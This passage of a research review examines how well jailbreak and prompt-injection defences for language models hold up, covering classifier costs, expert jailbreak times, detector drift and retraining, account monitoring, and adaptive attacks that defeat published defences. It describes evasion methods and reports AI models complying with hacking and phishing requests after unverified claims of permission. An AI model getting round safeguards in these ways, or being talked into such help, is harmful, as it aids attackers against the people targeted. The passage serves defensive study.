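| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

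The evidence that the system became cheaper to run is much stronger than the evidence that it became harder to break. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

The time needed to find a jailbreak is better evidence. Against the separate classifiers, four attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' estimates. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found such an attack against the two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Its one high-risk vulnerability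 took 30 hours to find.

Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% and says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 system. The researchers' rebuilt version of that design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the reduction from that rate is about a third.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has attacked several companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

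The same report contains the most cited evidence that filters are improving. Testers tried to get two models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes such progress to additional safeguards, including better safety training, filters like Anthropic's, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

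The test timed how long an expert took to find one attack that made the model comply with most of the forbidden requests. It did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute's team, calls time "a pretty rough metric". The comparison involves only two models. The expert used an already public attack on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model, so the 10 minutes leave out the time somebody else had spent discovering the public attack.

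Progress was also uneven. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Money and attention mostly explain why some subjects and models are better protected than others. A company may build a filter only for biology, leaving other subjects with only safety training. Biological weapons are also easier to filter than hacking, because fewer people have innocent reasons to ask about them. General intelligence contributes little by itself, so customers can't assume that a more capable model is better protected. In a public competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

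Later tests suggest that strong safeguards now cover hacking too, though experts can still get past them. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in April 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. According to the security firm Penligent, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks supported long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute had reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones if it kept testing.

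The 40-fold comparison has had no direct follow-up. The UK AI Security Institute's red team published seven posts in 2026 up to late November, and only the one from February was about a new way of jailbreaking models. Most of the others were about models that cheat, sabotage work or take unauthorised actions.

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures an attacker's costs in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of four leading models, in which researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and had software recombine them. There were 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by an expert, according to the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or hacking.

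Finding a jailbreak that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by random search would probably cost more than $14,000, a statistical lower bound. A thousand failures cannot rule out a working combination, but they limit how common such combinations can be, and therefore how cheaply a random search is likely to find one.

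All four models faced the same attacks, so the differences between them are informative. The price, however, applies only to an unskilled attacker with FAR.AI's tools. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, explains on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant*) that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, because the attacks did not adapt to refusals. For some models, an expert's guidance multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A $14,000 estimate also doesn't mean that no jailbreak exists. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government had restricted Fable 5 only weeks earlier because of a cybersecurity jailbreak.

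### Does a longer search make a model safer?

An attacker has to find a jailbreak only once, and then any number of people can use it. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and a thousand people copy it, that is about 25 seconds of work per person, and none of them needs the expert's skill. In the institute's 10-minute result, for example, the tester only had to apply an attack that someone else had published. The average search time is therefore a poor measure of safety unless we also know how long a jailbreak keeps working after it is found.

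When someone publishes a jailbreak, the developer can see it too. OpenAI states that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests again, and that it spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal jailbreaks itself. An attack posted on a public forum may therefore stop working soon. One that a small group keeps secret could work for much longer, and such a group may be more dangerous than the forum's readers. Making jailbreaks harder to find does more against casual misuse than against a well-funded team. OpenAI's stated aim for GPT-5.6's safeguards is similarly modest, "making malicious use at scale harder".

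An attacker whom Claude refuses may also try Grok, so FAR.AI argues that overall security depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. This weakens the case for any one company's filter, though less so when its model can do things that poorly guarded models cannot. That advantage is temporary, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and these models are only months behind. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

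Even a perfect filter on the best model would therefore delay hackers by only months. The institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can repair software or governments can prepare. Its value depends on whether they use it. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but probably not to build new defences against a pandemic.

The strongest reason to think longer searches for a jailbreak improve safety is that they are easier to notice. In Anthropic's tests of its final 2026 system, people made 198,000 attempts in about 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. At that pace, the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk vulnerability would have involved about 3,400 attempts, many of which the filter would have blocked. A company that monitors its accounts has a good chance of noticing a customer who repeatedly asks about nerve agents in strange ways, but without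 monitoring, the filter only delays the attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack in February 2026 defeated Anthropic's classifiers using about $330 and 660,000 queries, after months of development. The attack ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many flagged requests would probably have led to a ban. The institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one alone.

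## The case for watching known attack patterns and retraining

Antivirus software misses some malicious programs, and it misses more over time if nobody updates it. Vendors collect new malware, find a distinctive fragment of its code, called a signature, and send the signature to customers. Some defenders think operators can maintain jailbreak filters in much the same way. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compares jailbreak detectors to antivirus programs, which block known attacks and sometimes catch new ones. If the comparison holds, a filter's strength at release matters less than how quickly its operator notices a new jailbreak and updates the filter.

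The updates are necessary because of drift, a change over time in the attacks or ordinary requests that a filter receives. Attackers drop jailbreaks that have stopped working and share new ones, and ordinary users ask for new things. The filter's training examples then resemble its current traffic less and less.

### What a monitor can match

The simplest monitor is a list of phrases. People who copy a jailbreak usually copy its wording, so a list can work for a while. When Piet and colleagues sorted prompts from online forums, they noticed that many popular jailbreaks had "if you have understood" near the end. A search for this and similar phrases gave them 318 likely jailbreaks, of which 223 were genuine. They then read the remaining 1,320 prompts and found another 715 jailbreaks. Used as a filter, the phrase list would have caught about a quarter of the jailbreaks, and an attacker could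 have evaded it by changing a few words.

A trained classifier can also recognise reworded attacks, because it learns what many attacks have in common. It does much worse on disguises that its training examples did not include. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter from Meta, and it blocked 72% of them. When they disguised the same requests, the filter blocked 50% of those placed in a role-play template, 20% of those placed inside computer code, and 12% of those written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

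Neither method helps much if each request looks harmless by itself. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the pattern across many requests can show which the user is doing.

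A monitoring system at Anthropic reviews whole accounts. A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to particular interactions. Staff check those interactions before they act against the account. The system has also flagged harms that its instructions did not mention, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

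Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to assess harm. The team found the reports on whole accounts reliable in practice, but those reports are harder to check because they involve more interpretation. *Clio* (2024) describes a related Anthropic system that groups conversations from many users and has found coordinated misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

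### Ten months of jailbreaks

To measure how quickly a filter goes out of date, Piet and colleagues needed dated attacks and ordinary requests. Chatbot companies don't release their users' conversations for this, so the researchers built a substitute dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mostly from dated posts on sites such as Reddit and Discord.

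The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Only 76 of its jailbreaks suited the study. Nobody had recorded how often people used each one, so the researchers estimated this from the votes in 188 archived copies of the site. They imagined two kinds of user. A novice chooses a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). An experienced user follows trends, so the probability is proportional to how fast the net votes are rising.

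Suppose three jailbreaks have 60, 30 and 10 net votes, and today the first gained one vote, the second none and the third nine. A novice would choose the first 60% of the time, while an experienced user would choose the third 90% of the time. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, using the novice's or the experienced user's rule with equal probability for each draw. They attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

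They then trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month's data with labels checked by people, and ran it unchanged on the following nine months of data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of benign prompts, the model still caught most jailbreaks at the end, but the share it missed had risen from 0.2% to 5.5%.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Paying people to label every new prompt for the detector's weekly retraining would be far too expensive for a large service. Piet and colleagues tried self-labelling instead. Each week they used the current detector to label the new prompts, added these to the training data as if every label were correct, and trained a new detector for the following week.

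| Training after the first month | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human ones, which is surprising because a detector cannot learn from a jailbreak that it has labelled harmless. They worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly. A typical new one shared enough with older ones for the current detector to recognise it, though with less confidence. Training on it made the detector more confident about that form and better prepared for the next variation. Weekly retraining therefore let the detector keep up with changes that, after nine months, were too large for the original version to handle.

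Self-labelling depends on a good initial detector, because each retrained version is trained on the previous version's labels, including its mistakes. When the detector started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, compared with 99.8% for human labels. It caught 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months, which was no better than never retraining. At a looser threshold of 1% false positives, weekly retraining on its own labels reduced the share of jailbreaks caught from 98.0% to 97.5%.

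Attempts to save money also weakened the method. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, caught 99.7% at the 1% threshold with human labels but only 94.6% with its own labels. The full-size detector fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when the researchers kept only the half of each week's data it was least certain about, which was slightly worse than not retraining it.

The study's main result may not apply to a chatbot in 2026. All the data is from 2023, when most public jailbreaks were long texts that people copied from one another. The study excluded attacks that unfold over several turns and prompts written to obtain one particular answer. It also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to beat it, which makes any defence look more effective.

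The simulated timing may also have made the drift look smoother than it was. The researchers filled the gaps between archived copies with straight lines, and a jailbreak's total votes change slowly even if its users abandon it suddenly. Most of the attacks came from the same 76 templates, so the detector processed each template repeatedly. Self-labelling works only when change is gradual, so these choices probably favoured it.

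### Testing what a suspect prompt unlocks

Piet and colleagues expected self-labelling to fail on a completely new kind of jailbreak, so they built a second monitor that ignores what the prompt looks like. It relies on a universal jailbreak working with many different harmful requests.

The monitor first checks whether the model's reply to a prompt was harmful, and stops if it was not. This removes most ordinary traffic with little compute. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. If the replies contain at least five different types of harm, the monitor counts the template as a jailbreak.

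The different types matter because a long prompt written for a single purpose may lead the model to answer the original request instead of the substituted one. All ten replies would then be harmful in the same way, and the monitor would correctly classify the template as not a universal jailbreak.

On the 2023 data, this method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, with 1% false positives. The retrained detector did better on that data but much worse on two families of automated attack that were absent from it. These attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, use software to search for text that makes a model comply when attached to a harmful request. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, this method caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

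Many of the remaining failures happened because the language model could not separate nonsensical attack text from the request. The monitor has to wait for the reply, so it is better at discovering a new jailbreak than at blocking its first use. Staff could add the jailbreaks it finds to the detector's training data. In the researchers' test, counting a prompt as a jailbreak if either method flagged it raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

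### Why most alerts are false alarms

Of the 10 million prompts a service handles in a day, 1,000 might be jailbreak attempts. A detector as good as the best one in *JailbreaksOverTime* would catch 99.7% of the attempts, or 997. It would also flag 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless prompts, or 9,999. The operator would receive about 11,000 alerts, and about one in eleven would be an attack.

If each alert took a reviewer two minutes, the day's alerts would take about 370 hours to review, a full working day for 46 people. The monitor that tests suspect templates would be worse, with about 100,000 false alarms at a 1% false positive rate. That rate might be lower in practice, because the researchers generated replies with a weakly protected model that sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak.

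Self-labelling also works less well when attacks are rare. About one in six prompts in the 2023 data was a jailbreak, so at the same error rates, 99.5% of the prompts the detector labelled as attacks would have been attacks, compared with only 9% in the example. An operator who retrained on the example's labels would be adding ten harmless prompts marked as attacks for every real one. A stricter threshold would help but would miss more attacks. Human checks would also help, but they would bring back some of the labelling cost the method was meant to avoid.

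How much a false alarm affects a user depends on the response it triggers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes responses milder than a block, such as adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware. Repeated alerts can lead to an investigation of the account and then a warning or a ban.

Counting alerts by account can remove many of the false ones. Suppose the 10 million prompts come from 500,000 users who send 20 each, and an account goes to a reviewer after three alerts in a day. If false alarms were random, only about one harmless user every two days would be sent for review, while someone who tried 20 known jailbreaks would almost certainly be. In practice, false alarms are not random, and a chemistry teacher or a security engineer may set off the same filter every day. The threshold would also miss a person who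 pastes in one working jailbreak and leaves, because that would cause one alert at most.

Reviewing whole accounts also leads to mistakes. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and granted 1,700, or about 3%. That rate doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because some innocent users never appeal and some valid appeals may fail.

### How quickly operators can repair a filter

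The idea of relying on fast repair dates back at least to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that attackers had broken some of the best published defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The researchers tested this with six kinds of attack. For each, a language model used one successful jailbreak to write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then used these imitations to update five kinds of defence. The best defence, a classifier retrained on the imitations, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. In one test with unseen variants, they trained the defence on requests in simple codes and then attacked it with Morse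 code.

When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. Phrase patterns written by a language model also worked well against attacks of the same kind, but they lost much more of their advantage against the variants.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but did not measure how long that would take. They noted that fast repair suits harms that build up over many conversations. It offers little protection if one answer is enough to cause a disaster, since the repair comes after that answer.

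Later researchers have tried to automate the discovery of new attacks. Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts statistically unlike its training data. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one. If both distances are large, it treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and updates itself. In their tests, it flagged 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks as unfamiliar and typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

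A filter that updates itself only when it detects unusual wording misses harmful requests in ordinary language. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such filter, AdaptiveGuard, on two types of misinformation that a live filter had let through. The wording was not unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never detected a change and never updated itself.

Their own study is the best evidence that retraining can work outside a laboratory, because it concerns a commercial filter from the Chinese security company Sangfor. The company's staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the filter and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system runs the current filter on these and keeps every example that the filter misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the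 easier ones. It then trains a new filter, which goes into use only if it scores well on the new threat without scoring much worse on earlier ones.

From April to June 2026, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available training text, for which the language models could not write good examples. Each of the six threats that the researchers describe in detail took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The old manual method took 40 to 90 hours.

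Each repair seems to have been specific to its threat. Ming and colleagues measured the filter's performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a filter misses attacks or raises false alarms. The original filter scored 58 on requests disguised as mathematical notation. Five updates for other threats raised that score only to 69, and the update for that disguise then raised it to 97. The final version also scored 92 to 97 on attacks the researchers reproduced from published papers, so it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples.

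Antivirus updates work in roughly the same way and have a similar limitation. Some attacks will have succeeded before staff start to confirm a suspected problem, which is when the 16 hours begin. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges. Ming and colleagues kept the human check at the start because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples and corrupt the next version.

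Other designs are meant to anticipate new attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that regularly searches newly published research for jailbreak methods, for example every week or month. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a filter against an automated attacker that also keeps changing, and reports that the filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine tests. Both approaches could shorten the delay before a repair, provided real attackers use methods like the published or simulated ones.

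An operator can also cause drift by updating the model, even if attackers change nothing. Some filters work from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even a small update to the underlying model can silently break such a filter, and advises operators to retrain the filter after every model update. It also warns against relying on the filter's confidence scores to reveal the failure. Anthropic's probe reads its main model's internal activations, so it would presumably need similar care.

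### What real attackers typed

All these methods depend on attacks having a pattern to find. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, tests whether they do, using logs from people who used AI coding tools for hacking and fraud. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

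The researchers found that, most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Many attackers said they owned the target. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws, or as a "capture the flag" contest, in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. The researchers found no sophisticated encodings or elaborate tricks.

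One operator planned to send misleading "account update" emails to addresses from unrelated companies' lists. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own website, the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for the other companies' names. Another attacker asked for a tool to flood a home network with traffic, supposedly as a test. The model supplied the basic tool and began to object only as it became clear that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

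The logs cannot be used to estimate how often such claims work, because the logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and Cisco Talos does not count successes and refusals. Some models did respond with a request for proof. One refused to run an exploit against a company's live website without written authorisation, although in other conversations "it's my own site" was enough. Most of the cases also concern hacking, which is harder to filter than biological weapons.

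A phrase list would be almost useless against a plain claim of permission, because honest administrators also say that they own their servers. A classifier trained on jailbreaks would have little to match either, since such a claim doesn't resemble a jailbreak template. The classifier could instead look for dangerous tasks, such as writing a password-guessing tool, but security testers request those too. Cisco Talos found one apparently legitimate researcher whose instruction file listed the permitted targets, the forbidden ones and the payment for each type of flaw, but a criminal could write the same file.

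Reviewing the whole account lets a monitor compare a user's claims with later behaviour. One supposed home network turned out to include thousands of televisions, and an operator who described the work as a contest was breaking into live surveillance cameras. One fraudster had written into the assistant's permanent memory that all targets were "pre-approved" and that it should not refuse. Such an instruction is easier to find than a passing remark because it affects every later session.

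Even so, dangerous accounts may not stand out. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and gave each a risk score. The number of hacking techniques an account used was a weak guide to its score. A group that broke into government systems received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in having Claude carry out many stages of the attack with little human direction. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers with findings from the study. The study covered only accounts that Anthropic had caught, so it doesn't show how many others the company missed.

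Some attackers make review harder by dividing the work. Cisco Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that split an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents and gave them neutrally worded instructions. No agent had the whole plan, and Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. A monitor could connect the tasks if they all ran through one account, but not if the attacker spread them across several providers or ran some on a private model.

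When a prompt's wording is not enough to establish whether a user's claim is true, the provider can check the claim another way. Anthropic now sends some security work that could help either attackers or defenders through a Cyber Verification Program, so that approved professionals can continue. The decision then depends on the user's identity rather than the prompt's content, which makes this closer to an account check than to a filter.

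Identity checks don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model and bills the customer for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. Such an attack appears in monitoring as a sudden change in an established customer's behaviour, which may also have an innocent cause.

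Account review also requires the provider to keep and examine customers' conversations, which some customers will not accept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports on an arrangement developed with a group that represents large banks. The arrangement lets customers keep the records used to detect misuse in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. The banks had wanted to settle what automated review could access and when a person could look.

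The comparison with antivirus software has also become less encouraging. Antivirus updates slow attackers down because rebuilding malware takes time. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. An attacker could automate the rewriting of jailbreak prompts in the same way. A 16-hour repair would then protect users only until the attacker's software found another wording.

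## Do filters hold once the attacker adapts?

People who favour limits on what a session can reach, strong filters or steady retraining all accept that some attacks will get through. Their first disagreement is about what happens when an attacker studies a filter and changes the attack to get past it.

Most published results for filters come from static tests. These are easy to run and repeat, but they use jailbreaks written by people who had never seen the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and looks for whatever it misses.

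Filters can fail completely once the attacker adapts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable. Some automated attacks attach a string of gibberish to a harmful request, and the filter blocked all 100 prompts of that kind, so it would have looked perfect in a static test that used only those. It blocked none of 100 prompts that another program had built from fluent English sentences while checking them against the filter.

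Computer security researchers judge a defence only by how well it holds against attackers who adapt to it, because attackers choose what to send. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system works, and they call a cipher secure only if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Researchers who tried to protect image-recognition software from doctored pictures learned the same lesson more recently, as others kept breaking their defences with small variations on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think language-model research has repeated the mistake in a worse form, since many teams test their defences only against old lists of jailbreaks.

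### Twelve defences, attacked by people who knew them

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published attacks on twelve defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing a prompt, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways. Gradient methods used the model's internal calculations to choose each change. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model trained on the scores of its own attempts. In search, a language model rewrote the best prompts so far. In the fourth, people wrote the attacks, and more than 500 joined a competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they expected to work best and checked the automated successes by hand.

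Three of the defences add something to the prompt. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks outside text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds a warning tuned against known attacks. Fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO failed against 96% of gradient attacks and 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks.

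Training models on examples of attacks did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against three models trained this way. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had let through only 2% of fixed attacks.

Four of the defences were detectors, another name for filters. Attacks found by search got past three of them at least 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging much ordinary text.

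The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the outside text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it every time. MELON runs the task a second time without the user's request and flags any action that occurs in both runs, since the outside text must have caused it. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

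These rates also depend on the model behind the defence. The 1% figure for Spotlighting comes from a model that was specially trained against injection. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks succeeded far more often. The table shows Gemini's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated messages, travel bookings and office files.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
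|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The last column is most relevant to the claim that filters deter attackers by making attacks more laborious. Detectors raised the median number of queries in successful searches from 13 to between 21 and 46, but a program can send 46 queries in minutes. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

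OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. No fixed attack succeeded against it, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have shown any benefit from adding one. Adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 49% of the time against the model with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too.

People did better than the search program. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them may have attempted a task that the program tried once. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

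### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and gave their attackers ample computing power. They did not measure how much a real attacker would have to spend. Against the detectors, the search program also saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which an operator would normally hide. The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100% come from different benchmarks and cannot be used to rank the two defences.

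They also say that detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. The logs that Cisco Talos collected suggest that there are many of these.

Some of the competition's results support the claim that defences make attacks harder. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. But with PromptGuard, the success rate was higher on the defended version for five of six models. A detector can hardly make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned. Success rates per submission from an open competition are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim.

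Most of the detectors were small text classifiers, much simpler than Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. That added complexity is only limited reason to expect Anthropic's classifiers to hold, since the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026 defeated them too.

### What the tests of 2026 add

Several later studies tested defences against attackers who could adapt, though these attackers were usually weaker. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) gave an attacking model ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. After each failed attempt, the model received the reply and notice of the failure, then tried again. The paper compared three defences: a reminder of the safety rules, Spotlighting, and a layered defence that combined both with a check of the reply.

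| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence helped, with the lowest attack success rate throughout. A buyer who compared the two simpler defences on Llama using fixed prompts would have seen almost no difference, even though Spotlighting was nearly twice as easy to defeat. The models are small, so their success rates may not carry over to leading systems.

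The attacker gained much more from retrying than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, the layered defence failed on 48 when the attacker could read the replies and on 41 when it could not. This suggests that hiding the reason for a refusal would not protect a system much.

Other researchers report defences that survived adaptive attacks. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker with full access to a model and its detector could reduce one existing detector's true positive rate to almost zero. They then built a detector that tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes across the model's layers. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts, while jailbreaks start near harmful ones and move away. The new detector still caught 85% of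 jailbreaks under an attack designed to evade it.

That is a strong result, because the attacker had more access than a customer of a closed model would. But Zhang and colleagues set their detectors to flag up to 5% of harmless prompts, which is far too many for a busy service. They also designed both the detectors and the attack on them. Data Sentinel's designers had also tested it against adaptive attacks and reported almost no misses, but Nasr and colleagues then defeated it in every trial.

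*GuardrailAgent* reports that its detector resisted two adaptive attacks. One added standard injection phrases to known jailbreaks, and the other reworded jailbreaks so that they no longer resembled the examples in the detector's database. The rewording got more prompts past the database, but another part of the system caught more of them, and the overall detection rate rose. An attacker who targeted both parts at once might have done better.

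*DARWIN* trains a filter against a changing attacker, a method with some precedent. Nasr and colleagues report that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks during training, and then only against the types of attack it included. DARWIN's detection rate comes from benchmarks, though, so it does not show how well the filter would work against someone trying to evade it.

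### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can also adapt within one conversation by rephrasing a refused request or approaching it gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a Cisco report, compared 15 closed models on single prompts and on conversations of this kind. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and had about 97 conversations, with roughly five attacks per conversation.

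| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks in conversation that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
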